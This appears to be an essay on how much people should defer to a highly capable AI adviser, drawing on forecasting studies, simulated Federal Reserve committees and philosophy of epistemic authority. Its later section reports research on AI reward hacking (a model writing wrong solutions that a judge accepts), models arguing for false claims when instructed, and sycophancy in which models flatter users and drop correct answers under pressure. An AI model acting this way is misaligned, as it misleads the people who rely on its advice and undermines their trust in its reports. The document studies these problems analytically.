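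In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev at the Bank of Russia tested whether models obey an instruction about what to ignore when forecasting. They gave each model the same statistics and instruction in two prompts, one giving the real date and the other a date far in the future. A model that obeyed the instruction would give similar forecasts both times, but none of the models they tested did.

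One of their examples shows how hard it is to spot the problem by reading a model's reasoning. They gave the Chinese model Kimi K2 some American statistics from spring 2005, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. The model forecast 5.0%, citing only how the Federal Reserve had behaved in the 1990s. The rate in mid-May 2006 was 5%. The reasoning may have been sound, or the model may have reproduced the answer from its training data and generated reasons to fit it.

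A model's memory can even include figures that nobody had at the time. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve economists, found that language models recall some recent statistics precisely but mix the first published figures with later revisions. Someone forecasting at the time would have had only the first figures.

The safest test of an AI's economic forecasts is to ask about the future and wait for the outcome. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo for US inflation forecasts every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They also asked it to forecast as if from dates between 2019 and April 2024. Its forecasts for the past dates were comparable to those from existing methods, but its forecasts of the real future were largely inaccurate and hardly responded to changes in inflation. The prompts included no recent statistics and the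 model's knowledge probably ended in April 2023, so the test partly measured how well it could forecast from old information. Its good results for 2021 and 2022, which came before that cutoff, are still hard to attribute to skill.

### Live tests on economic statistics

Newer models that can search the web do much better. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate 16 American statistics, such as inflation and housing starts, for November 2025 to March 2026. The models updated their estimates every hour in the weeks before each release. They were mainly compared with the median estimate from Bloomberg's survey of economists.

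The researchers wanted errors to count for more when a statistic matters more to the economy, so they used share prices. Past data show how far American share prices usually move when a statistic comes out higher or lower than economists expected. For each release, the researchers worked out what price change a model's estimate implied and compared it with the actual change over 35 minutes. If M is the model's total squared error and C is the error from simply assuming that the economists were right, the model's score is

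(C − M) / (C + M)

A positive score means a model did better than the economists. GPT-5 tied with them, scoring 0.004, and the other three models did somewhat worse. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to the statistic, so even perfect estimates would score well below 1, which makes small differences in skill hard to detect.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. The models did better than the economists on production and housing, where new data come out often, and worse on consumer spending and inflation. In a simulated betting market on consumer prices, the economists beat all four models, as did estimates from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland.

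In the summer of 2026, the team tried splitting the work among three copies of one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. One copy did the research, another checked it and a third directed them. The group scored 0.020, compared with −0.080 for the model working alone. The model alone predicted much larger differences between the statistics and the economists' estimates than there were, and it got the direction right only 38% of the time. The group made smaller corrections and got the direction right 54% of the time. This is a modest skill at forecasting figures only weeks away.

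A model can also match the figures without understanding them. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) tested the much older GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, just before British inflation surged. Over short horizons, its answers tracked official statistics and what households told the Bank of England, but it lacked a consistent model of what drives consumer prices, which a policy adviser would need.

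### Simulated central banks

Researchers have come closer to testing policy judgement by using language models to simulate the committee that sets American interest rates. In the largest such study, *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) gave 12 copies of GPT-4o the biographies and views of the real members and the data available before each meeting. The copies discussed the economy, each proposed a rate, and then they voted.

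Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated committee's rate differed from the real one by an average of 0.083 percentage points. The committee usually leaves the rate alone, so someone who always predicted no change would have missed by only 0.126 points on average. The 74 meetings where the rate changed are a better test, and there the simulation missed by an average of 0.128 points, compared with 0.370 for the no-change rule. The discussion did not improve accuracy, since a formula that combined the members' initial opinions was slightly closer overall, with an average error of 0.075 points.

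Memory is a worry here too, since GPT-4o could state the real decision for 97% of the meetings when asked directly. Kazinnik and Sinclair reply that the simulation did about as well on the 22 meetings after the model's training data ended, and that nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome it could recall. Those errors are decent evidence that it wasn't just recalling answers. The 22 meetings are weaker evidence because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue, skill and hidden memory look alike in samples that small. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) has an even smaller sample. Its simulated committee got 93.75% of decisions right in 2023 and 2024, which matches 15 out of 16 scheduled meetings.

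These studies measure how closely AI matches the Federal Reserve's decisions. If the real committee raised rates too slowly in 2022, a simulation that copied it perfectly would have made the same mistake. The actual simulation tended to raise rates by half a point that year when the committee raised them by three-quarters. The study counts this difference as an error, but nobody can rerun 2022 to find out which increase would have been better.

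The simulation is more useful for showing how much an adviser's recommendation depends on the people it is imitating. Kazinnik and Sinclair invented an economy with high inflation and rising unemployment, and gave the same data to three versions of the committee. The committee with its actual members cut rates by 0.66 percentage points by the end of the year. When four of the 12 were replaced by past members known for worrying about inflation, it raised rates by 0.43 points. When the four replacements were known for worrying about jobs, it cut rates by 1.24 points. A public campaign by the president for a one-point cut also moved the outcome by about a tenth of a point, although it gave the members no new information about the economy. A council that consults such a system should therefore ask it the same question under different assumptions about the adviser's priorities.

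### What evidence can settle about the rent cap

Rent control is easier to study than recessions, because a city contains thousands of buildings and the rules often treat similar ones differently. In 1994, for example, San Francisco voters extended rent control to small apartment buildings built before 1980 but not to newer ones. Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian (2019) compared the two groups. They found that landlords who came under rent control cut the supply of rental housing by 15%, partly by selling to people who would live in the homes, and that tenants became about 20% less likely to move.

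The San Francisco study supports the system's forecast that the number of rented homes will fall. The system predicts a fall of a tenth, or 40,000 of the city's 400,000 rented homes. A 15% fall in the city's 200,000 capped flats, like the one in San Francisco, would remove 30,000. These figures are close enough to make the forecast believable, but the study measured what happened when rent control began. This city's landlords have had a cap for some time, and those most eager to sell may already have done so.

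The council should also note that the system is counting only rented homes. A flat that a landlord sells to its new occupier is no longer a rented home, but someone still lives in it. Ending the cap could therefore add far fewer homes than the 50,000 rented homes that the system predicts. Housing records can show how much of the difference in rented homes comes from new buildings and how much from flats that would otherwise have been sold.

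The estimate that 25,000 households would have to move is the easiest of the system's causal claims to test. The council plans to end the cap over four years, so it could draw lots to decide which quarter of the buildings lose it first. With about 50,000 flats in the first group and 150,000 still capped, a difference of one percentage point in the share of households that leave in the first year should be clearly detectable. The council could then stop or slow down if many more households left than the system had predicted.

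Drawing lots would reveal much less about newcomers' rents. People look for flats all over the city, so new homes in one district affect rents in the others, and comparing the two groups of buildings would not show this. A comparison between cities would, but few cities have ended similar caps, and they differ in many other ways. The first year also would not show how much builders will build once they believe the cap is gone for good. A superintelligence could probably make better use of this evidence than any housing department, but the 50,000 would remain its least certain figure, and it could take years to find out whether the housing researchers who say the new flats will come late are right.

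## How far to change your mind when a better analyst disagrees

The council has to vote on the rent cap long before anyone can check the 50,000 homes, so each councillor must decide now how much to believe the system. The general who gives the ceasefire a 20% chance of lasting, when the system gives it 70%, has the same problem. We assume for now that the system reports what it believes.

Under Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, from *Superintelligence*, everyone who disagrees with the system should defer to it, because it is more likely to be right than people are. The EA Forum calls this principle a heuristic. The principle compares the system with people in general, but someone who disagrees with the system usually thinks the question at hand is an exception. It also doesn't help someone who wants to move only part of the way toward the system's view.

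### The expert rule

Philosophers who study probability have a precise rule for complete deference. You treat someone as an expert on a subject if, for every claim H about it,

your credence in H, given that the expert's credence in H is x, = x

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives the example of a weather forecaster whom Elga treats as an expert. If her credence in rain is 60%, his is too. A general who treated the system as an expert on ceasefires would move from 20% to the system's 70% without needing to know how it reached that figure.

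Roussos (2020) explains in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* that the rule is closely linked to calibration. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% are true, so someone who knows nothing else about one of those claims should give it 70% too. Roussos imagines opening a weather app and seeing, to your surprise, a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. To update in the standard way, with Bayes' rule, you would need to have already had a credence in a London hurricane and a view about how likely the app was to show exactly 30%. Hardly anyone has either. Roussos thinks policymakers are often in this position when scientists advise them. Copying the expert's number is an easy way for them to improve their own, even if the expert is imperfectly calibrated, because they don't know which way the expert is off.

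An expert's calibration isn't enough reason to adopt their forecast if you know something they don't. Suppose 70% of ceasefires last. Ana, who gives every ceasefire a 70% chance, is perfectly calibrated, but Ben can pick out the safer ones, of which 90% last. If he followed the expert rule with Ana, he would lower his forecasts for those to 70% and make them less accurate. The rule therefore suits people who have nothing to add to the expert's estimate, meaning that the expert is epistemically efficient relative to them. It also fails when experts disagree, because a minister can't adopt both numbers if one superintelligent system gives a ceasefire 70% and another gives it 40%.

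A stranger problem arises when experts doubt themselves. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) try to solve it in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose the system is the best judge of the war but is only 90% sure that it is. A minister who assumes it is the best judge, and then copies all its opinions, ends up only 90% sure of her own assumption. A superintelligence would presumably have some such doubts, so the problem is more than a technicality.

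One popular repair is to adopt the opinion that the expert would have if it learned what its own opinions were. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In their counterexample, the system gives heads a 20% chance if a coin has landed heads and an 80% chance if it has landed tails. If the system learned its own credence, it could work out how the coin had landed, so it passes the repaired test. But anyone who bet on the side it favoured would lose every time.

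They propose that you defer to someone if you would prefer to make any decision using that person's opinions instead of your own, which they compare to giving the person power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the person's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure. You can also defer on one subject only, as when you trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. Because the test combines the expert's opinions with your own goals, a minister could use the system's 70% in every decision about the ceasefire without letting it decide how much the province matters.

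### More information or better judgement

An adviser may deserve deference because she knows more than you or because she weighs evidence better. The philosopher Ned Hall drew this distinction, and Elga uses a similar one to work out what to do when you know something your adviser doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't copy her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore it either. He should adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru:

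your credence in H, given the guru's opinions, = the guru's credence in H given X

Here X is whatever you know and the guru doesn't.

In the war case, suppose the general first thought the ceasefire was as likely to last as to fail. A spy then brought him a plan for rearmament, which he thinks is four times as likely to exist if the ceasefire is going to fail. That lowered his odds that it will last to 1 to 4, or 20%. The system's 70% is odds of 7 to 3. If the system hasn't seen the plan, would read it as he does and has no other evidence that overlaps with it, he should divide the system's odds by four, which gives 7 to 12, or about 37%. If the system has already taken the plan into account, he should move all the way to 70%.

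The general's "four times as likely" is a judgement about evidence, and the system is better at judging evidence. He should show the system the plan if he can and ask for a new estimate. If the plan is too secret to share, he has to rely on his own judgement, and his 37% will be only as reliable as that judgement.

### Advisers who are better than you but not perfect

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. He would not believe his forecaster if she were confident that it would rain eggplants. Even a perfect adviser doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people make mistakes about which advisers are good.

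For an imperfect adviser, he proposes looking at the disagreement from the outside. Your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if you disagreed. The general should therefore ask how often he would have expected to be right in disagreements with the system about ceasefires. If his honest answer is one time in ten, he should now think he has a 10% chance of being right, however convincing his own reasoning seems. ("Before" needn't mean earlier in time. If he formed his view of the war years ago, he can set that reasoning aside and judge the system on everything else he knows about it.)

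Elga's argument for this uses two friends who are equally good at judging horse races. Suppose one of them is 70% confident that he is right whenever they disagree about which horse won. After many races, he will be almost certain that he is the better judge. That is absurd, because he has learned only that they disagree, not which horses won. A general who sided with himself in every disagreement would make the same mistake. After 20 disagreements, he would count 20 errors against the system and stop thinking of it as the better analyst, perhaps before any of the ceasefires had ended.

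You can sometimes reject another person's answer because it looks absurd. Two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 each while the other gets $280. The first can reasonably be confident that the second is wrong, because she would have expected beforehand to be right in any disagreement where her friend's answer looked absurd. This reasoning is weaker against a superintelligence, because a much better analyst should reach more conclusions that look absurd but are true, just as a strong chess program makes winning moves that look like blunders. The general would need evidence from past cases that the system's strange conclusions tend to be wrong before rejecting one for looking absurd.

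Elga's view seems to require people to give up their opinions on almost every controversial topic, since intelligent people disagree about them all. He replies that people rarely regard their political opponents as equally good judges. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, whether people have souls, and whether rights are central to ethics. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is usually wrong about closely related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too.

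A citizen might dismiss the system in the same way, because he thinks it is also wrong about the neighbour's president and about why the last ceasefire failed. But unlike Beth, the system has a score on forecasts whose outcomes everyone accepts, so the citizen can rate it without relying on his politics, at least on the forecast. Elga concedes that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

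### Letting the authority's judgement replace yours

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a more demanding view in her 2012 book on epistemic authority. An epistemic authority is a source much better placed than you to know the truth in some field, and able and prepared to help you know it. Zagzebski argues that an authority's judgement should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them, a view philosophers call preemption. She took the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but she stops because the law requires it, without weighing those other reasons.

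The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose you give an authority's opinion extra weight but still follow your own when you feel strongly enough. You will make mistakes as rarely as the authority does in the cases where you follow it, but as often as you always did in the rest. Raz concludes that you can match the authority's accuracy only by following it every time.

Zagzebski also describes experiments in which people did worse than rats. A light flashed green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the task was to guess the next colour. People guessed green about 75% of the time, so they were right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats chose green every time and were right 75% of the time.

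Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa's point that someone who worries about her own bias can't escape it by thinking further, because that thinking may be biased too. This seems a better argument for preemption than the rat example. A general who can't bear to lose the province will probably also be biased when he decides how much weight to give the system's advice.

### Weighing it with your other evidence

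Lackey and others defend the total evidence view, on which you should weigh an authority's judgement together with your own reasons. That judgement may far outweigh your reasons, but it doesn't replace them.

One of Lackey's objections to preemption is that it can make terrible beliefs rational. A woman raised among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's teachings will survive her reflection better than anything she works out alone, because the group taught her how to reflect. By Zagzebski's standard, she is then justified in believing them.

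Zagzebski replies to a similar worry with the case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. The patient could tell from such outrageous advice that the doctor was no authority, so she would have no reason to follow it. Lackey answers that the patient can find the advice outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about pills, which is the kind of weighing that preemption is supposed to rule out.

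She also argues that the track-record argument doesn't establish preemption. The rats succeed by choosing green every time, and a person who kept all her own reasons but let the authority outweigh them would do just as well as someone who discarded them. Lackey says that someone who followed the authority except when she was certain it was wrong would do even better. On yes-or-no questions, though, that exception helps only if people who feel certain that the authority is wrong are right more than half the time. The patient would be right, but the woman among the white supremacists also feels certain.

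Lackey's most practical objection is that someone who has spent years ignoring all evidence except an authority's word has nothing to fall back on if they lose faith in that authority. A country that had relied on one system for every military judgement would be in this position if it found a serious fault in the system during a war.

Christoph Jäger raises a different objection in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). Preemption also applies when you and the authority already agree, and then it makes you give up good reasons for a true belief without correcting any error. He thinks the same problem arises when you both lean the same way but with different confidence. Suppose a second general and the system start from even odds and use entirely separate evidence. She estimates an 80% chance that the ceasefire will last, and the system estimates 70%. Their odds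 are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, which combine to 28 to 3, or about 90%. If she replaced her judgement with the system's, she would drop to 70%, even though its estimate is further evidence that the ceasefire will last.

Jäger wants authorities to be more like Socrates and help people see how their own reasons fit together. Lackey similarly compares experts to witnesses at a trial, who advise the jury but don't dictate the verdict. She thinks people can judge advisers partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they answer questions, even when nobody can tell which adviser is more reliable. This is a risky way to choose between advisers, because a clear explanation can be wrong, and the right explanation of a war may be too complicated for any minister to follow. But explanations give a minister something to tell the public. Ward's *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (2016)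 argues that only a weak form of deference suits English courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on experts. A government that proposes to cede a province surely needs a public justification of that kind.

### When the better analyst is right 95% of the time

An example with figures shows how much of this dispute is about probabilities. Take yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the start. The system is right 95% of the time and a person is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, 1,000 questions should turn out like this:

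| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 665 | 285 |
| System wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the system is right on 285 of them. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is therefore

0.285 / (0.285 + 0.035) ≈ 89%

When they agree, it is 665/680, or about 98%.

Someone who replaces her own judgement with the system's will say 95% in both situations. Someone who weighs the two judgements will say 89% or 98%, depending on the situation. Both always choose the system's answer, so both are right 950 times. Raz is correct that nobody can be right more often by sometimes siding with herself. But the person who weighs the judgements has better probabilities, because she knows which of the system's answers are more likely to be right. Her Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0458, compared with 0.0475 for the person who always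 says 95%. She is slightly more accurate than the authority, which Raz's argument seemed to rule out.

Now suppose the system has already taken all the person's reasons into account, so that it is right 95% of the time whether or not she agrees. Her disagreement then leaves the probability that the system is right at 95%. She can still be right on 70% of the 1,000 questions overall. They would disagree on about 278 of them, and she would be right on about 14 of those. If she lowered the system's 95% to 89% because she disagreed, she would be counting her own reasons twice.

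The two sides are largely describing these two situations. Raz assumes that no other relevant information is available, and in that case a defender of the total evidence view should also say 95%. If the person has reasons that the system has not considered, 89% is the better answer, and Raz's argument doesn't apply. The two sides still disagree about whether she should keep her own reasons in mind when they no longer affect the number. Lackey's and Jäger's points about understanding, and about having something to fall back on, are good grounds for doing so.

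The records also limit how far she can trust herself. Even if she were right all 50 times the system was wrong, she would still be wrong on 300 of the questions it got right. The system would then be right in 300 of their 350 disagreements, or 86%. To justify backing her own answer, she needs a reason to think that this question is unlike most of the others, not just the fact that the system sometimes makes mistakes.

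Giving everyone's opinion some weight can also go wrong. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) uses the distinction between preemption and weighing to classify how language models in a team treat one another's views. In one test, the researchers told one member to sabotage the team's answer in a Moon survival exercise. The answers were barely worse, apparently because the majority outvoted the saboteur. A majority can outvote the team's best member in the same way, which is presumably the danger the paper's title refers to.

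### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Philosophers disagree about whether these arguments apply to AI, because they disagree about what an authority needs. Lange (2025) compares two views in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Alvin Goldman thinks an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them. For Rico Hauswald, being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge is enough. Hauswald and Lange both accept that an AI can be an epistemic authority.

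*Experts or Authorities* (2024) argues that AI systems can't be experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that they lack. On this view, an AI system can be an authority only together with a person who has properly mastered it. Boisseau (2026) also rejects the comparison between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that AI may be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

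The 95% example holds whichever side of this argument is right. People adopt a thermometer's reading even though it has no beliefs or understanding. But the critics have a point about new situations, because a system's understanding affects whether its good record will continue. A system that has learned which cities build more homes, without understanding why, may stop being right when builders' expectations change.

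### Lange's four grounds for withholding deference

Lange agrees with Lackey that people should weigh an authority's judgement together with their own reasons, and thinks the case for this is even stronger with AI. People who see a system succeed repeatedly may assume that it has already considered their reasons. In the example above, they would say 95% when they should say 89%. Lange also points out that AI systems don't hesitate or show self-doubt, and that many give no reasons. A doctor who lets such a system's diagnosis replace her own reasoning has no reasons to support her conclusion. This applies less to language models, which readily give reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

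His own rule is to defer to a proven AI system by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds.

| Ground | When it applies | How it might arise in the war case |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The question lies outside the field where people have shown the system to be reliable | The neighbour has a weapon that no army has used before |
| Undermined reliability | There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors | The system has been too hopeful about most earlier ceasefires |
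| Conflicting authority | A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees | Another system gives the ceasefire 40% |
| Novel evidence | You have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The general has the secret plan for rearmament |

The list is useful, but it mostly covers when to stop deferring, not how far to move. If none of the grounds applies, you defer, which is hard to tell apart from preemption with exceptions. If one does apply, you would usually be wrong to return to your own opinion too. The general's secret plan justified 37%, not the 20% he started with, so he should treat the grounds as reasons to move less than the whole way.

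No human analyst would be nearly as reliable as a superintelligence, so the only conflicting authority would be another AI. Two systems that learned from similar data could make the same mistake, so their agreement would be less reassuring. New evidence would often be easy to deal with, because people could give it to the system and ask again, as Lange himself suggests.

Lange hopes that looking for these grounds will keep professionals from losing their skills. That seems optimistic if the system is very good, because a doctor who finds a reason to object once a year gets little practice. Lange accepts that few current AI systems meet his conditions for being an authority, although some that read medical images come close.

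### Alexander and the treaty forecasts

Scott Alexander's continued support for a treaty to slow down AI, despite two discouraging AI forecasts in July 2026, is a good test of the list. In the version he describes in Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would agree to cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system put the chance of this at 1%, and Preseen's put it at 2.2%. The movement he belongs to had recently put most of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment, then decided that the question was probably not one that AI forecasters are good at.

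This is Lange's domain mismatch, and it has some force. Forecasters earn their scores on questions such as who will win the next election, and a verified treaty on AI would be unprecedented. Alexander also notes that AI experts, including many people who share his concerns, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But that record is about technology, and a treaty also depends on what two governments are willing to sign. Alexander mentions no evidence that AI experts are especially good at predicting what governments will sign.

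The other grounds help Alexander less. The best forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but it isn't clear which way that error would bias a forecast of a treaty. Faster progress might frighten the two governments into an agreement or make them more determined to win. He cites no comparable authority with a higher estimate, and the two systems roughly agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since AI forecasters are usually built on a few leading language models and may make the same mistakes. If he knew something hopeful about the campaign for the treaty, he could have given it to the systems and asked again, but he doesn't report doing so.

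One way to tell a reason from an excuse is to see whether the person also applies it to forecasts that don't bother him. Nobody has scored the two systems on 14-year forecasts of medical research either, yet Alexander didn't dismiss their forecasts about colds in 2040 as outside their field. He was fairly impressed by how close those came to a human superforecaster's, but he reported no human forecast for the treaty. He acknowledges that it is "a bad look" to reject the AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his worldview.

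Doubting that a system can forecast well in a particular field also doesn't justify ignoring its forecast. Suppose Alexander would have given the treaty a 20% chance on his own, and thinks there is an even chance that the systems' forecasts are worthless on this question. If they aren't worthless, he accepts 2%. His credence should then be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. He should stay at 20% only if he is sure the forecasts are worthless. His own 20% would also be a forecast in a field where he had no tested record.

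He may not learn much from the outcome. He would be only about 1.2 times as likely to see no treaty if the chance of one were 2% as if it were 20%, so he could go on thinking he had been right. He would learn more by writing down, before he asks the systems, which kinds of question he trusts them on, and by tracking how accurate the forecasts he rejects turn out to be. He could also accept the 2% forecast and keep campaigning, if he thought the treaty valuable enough to pursue at those odds.

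The general could claim that five-year ceasefires are outside the system's field too. He is probably right if he means that nobody has scored its forecasts of them, but the same is true of his own. The lack of scores gives him a good reason to be less sure of the system's 70%, but no reason to go back to his 20%.

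## Whether the system's stated conclusion can be believed

The general who moved from 20% to 37% treated the system's 70% as its real opinion. The expert rule depends on the same assumption, but you can only copy the number the system reports. If that number might not be the system's real opinion, there is much less reason to defer to it.

### The limit that insincerity sets

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that ceding the province is the best option by your own values, and the system then advises ceding it. Suppose also that the system is honest and gives the right advice 95% of the time, whichever option is best. The chance that ceding is best and the system advises it is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095. The chance that ceding is a mistake and the system advises it anyway is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. After hearing the advice, you should raise your estimate from 10% to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or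 about 68%.

Now add a 10% chance that the system is insincere, meaning that it would advise ceding the province whatever the truth. If ceding is best, the chance of hearing this advice is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955. If it isn't, the chance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145. Your credence should then be

(0.1 × 0.955) / (0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.145) ≈ 42%

A cleverer system hardly helps. Even if the system never makes a mistake, the same 10% chance of insincerity holds you to 53%. To see why, let a be the system's accuracy and s the chance that it is insincere. The advice multiplies your odds by

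[(1 − s)a + s] / [(1 − s)(1 − a) + s]

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below s, so the advice multiplies your odds by at most 1/s. If s is 10%, the advice multiplies them by at most 10. Starting odds of 1 to 9 would then rise to at most 10 to 9, which is a probability of about 53%.

| Chance of insincerity | 95% accurate | 99% accurate | Never wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
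| 0% | 68% | 92% | 100% |
| 1% | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| 5% | 52% | 65% | 69% |
| 10% | 42% | 50% | 53% |
| 20% | 31% | 35% | 36% |

An infallible adviser with a 5% chance of being insincere deserves about as much weight as an honest one who is wrong one time in 20. If you began with 10% confidence in the system's conclusion, its advice could raise that to 90% only if the chance of insincerity were below about 1.2%, however able the system was. Past some level of ability, the advice gains weight only if you have more trust in the system's sincerity.

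Surprising advice should also make you more suspicious of the adviser. An honest, 95% accurate system had only a 14% chance of telling you to cede the province, while an insincere one was certain to. Hearing that advice should therefore raise your estimate of the chance that the system is insincere from 10% to 44%. Someone who already thought there was a 50% chance that ceding was best would raise theirs from 10% to only 18%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same advice and still disagree about whether the system is sincere, as well as about the war.

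It also matters which way you suspect the system would mislead you. You might suspect that it wants the war to go on because its owner also makes drones. Any advice to cede the province would then be sincere, so it takes you to 68%, just as if you were sure the system was honest.

### Aims that differ from yours

The 10% figure is invented, and nobody knows the right one for a system that doesn't exist. But research on current models shows several ways an AI system's advice can be untrue.

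When developers don't know the right answers, they often train a model by rewarding answers that a person or another AI approves of. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how this affects accuracy. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using the approval of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. They knew the right answers but didn't use them in the training. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

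Kenton and colleagues also cite two findings from 2025. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can encourage convincing answers that contain factual errors. MacDiarmid and colleagues observed that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become misaligned more broadly.

These results show that training can reward something other than the truth without the trainers noticing. They don't show that models have secret plans, because a model can learn to win approval without any intent to deceive. Kenton's team noticed the problem only because it had the correct answers, which nobody has for questions such as whether a ceasefire will last five years.

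### The owner's influence

A system may also serve whoever controls it. Current models will argue for a position because someone told them to. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to defend both true and false statements about scientific and technological developments, and it did. The simulated Federal Reserve committee is a subtler example. Someone who saw only its recommendation would not have known how much it depended on which members the researchers had chosen.

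In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the best models. They cite research from 2025 in which conversations with AI shifted voters' preferences, so this power could be considerable. However, their experiments didn't look for developers who were doing this.

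A government could demand to see the instructions given to its adviser. This would reveal a crude order to favour ceding the province, but not a preference that the developer had trained into the model.

### Telling users what they want to hear

Flattery is the best documented of the three problems. Researchers call it sycophancy and trace it partly to training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46% of their answers when the user simply asked whether they were sure. Two studies from 2025 found that models also change their positions and become less accurate when users keep pressing them over a long conversation.

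*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026), which summarises that earlier work, examined what models do when a user disagrees. The researchers wrote 210 questions on seven subjects, from health to politics, divided equally among requests for facts, explanations and advice. After each answer, a simulated user objected in one of six ways, such as calling the answer false, asking what it was based on or denying that the model was qualified to advise. Each objection had a mild, a medium and a strong version. The study collected 32,340 replies from 14 models.

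The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. But they validated the user, for example by apologising or praising the objection, in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2%. They apologised explicitly in a third of replies, and in 59% of those they left the original claim unchanged. A minister who hears "You're absolutely right" therefore has to check whether the system's estimate changed, because the phrase doesn't show that it has changed its conclusion.

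The objections contained no new evidence, and about 96% of the models' factual answers were right to begin with, so a model that gave up a factual claim was usually giving up a correct one. For advice, the researchers can't say whether the models were right to hold firm. Another AI classified the replies, and it agreed with a human expert about what had happened to the claim only 71% of the time. Two human experts agreed with each other about as often, so the finer distinctions are rough.

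Differences in ability didn't explain how often models abandoned their claims. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, a small DeepSeek model in 40%, and another small model, from Qwen, in about 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers class among the leading models, was one of the three least likely to keep its claim. They attribute the differences to choices in training, so whether a superintelligence flatters people may depend on how its developer trained it. If it did flatter them, it would presumably be harder to catch than a less able model, since it could adjust its estimate slightly and give a good reason.

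In the war case, flattery is unlikely to explain the advice, because two-thirds of citizens and many of the generals reject it. A minister who privately wants to end the war has more reason to suspect that the system is flattering him. A general who argues with the system until it lowers its estimate that the ceasefire will last from 70% to 45% has learned nothing about the ceasefire unless he gave it new information. He could test this by asking a colleague to start a new conversation and argue just as hard that the ceasefire will last. If the estimate rises to 85%, the system is adjusting it to match what its users argue.

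### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Judging the system's reasons yourself may not remove all these doubts, because AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three studies, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how much each type of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

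| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the ten proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies beat the AI's average. People are clearly not near the limit in persuasion, though Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that they are near it in forecasting.

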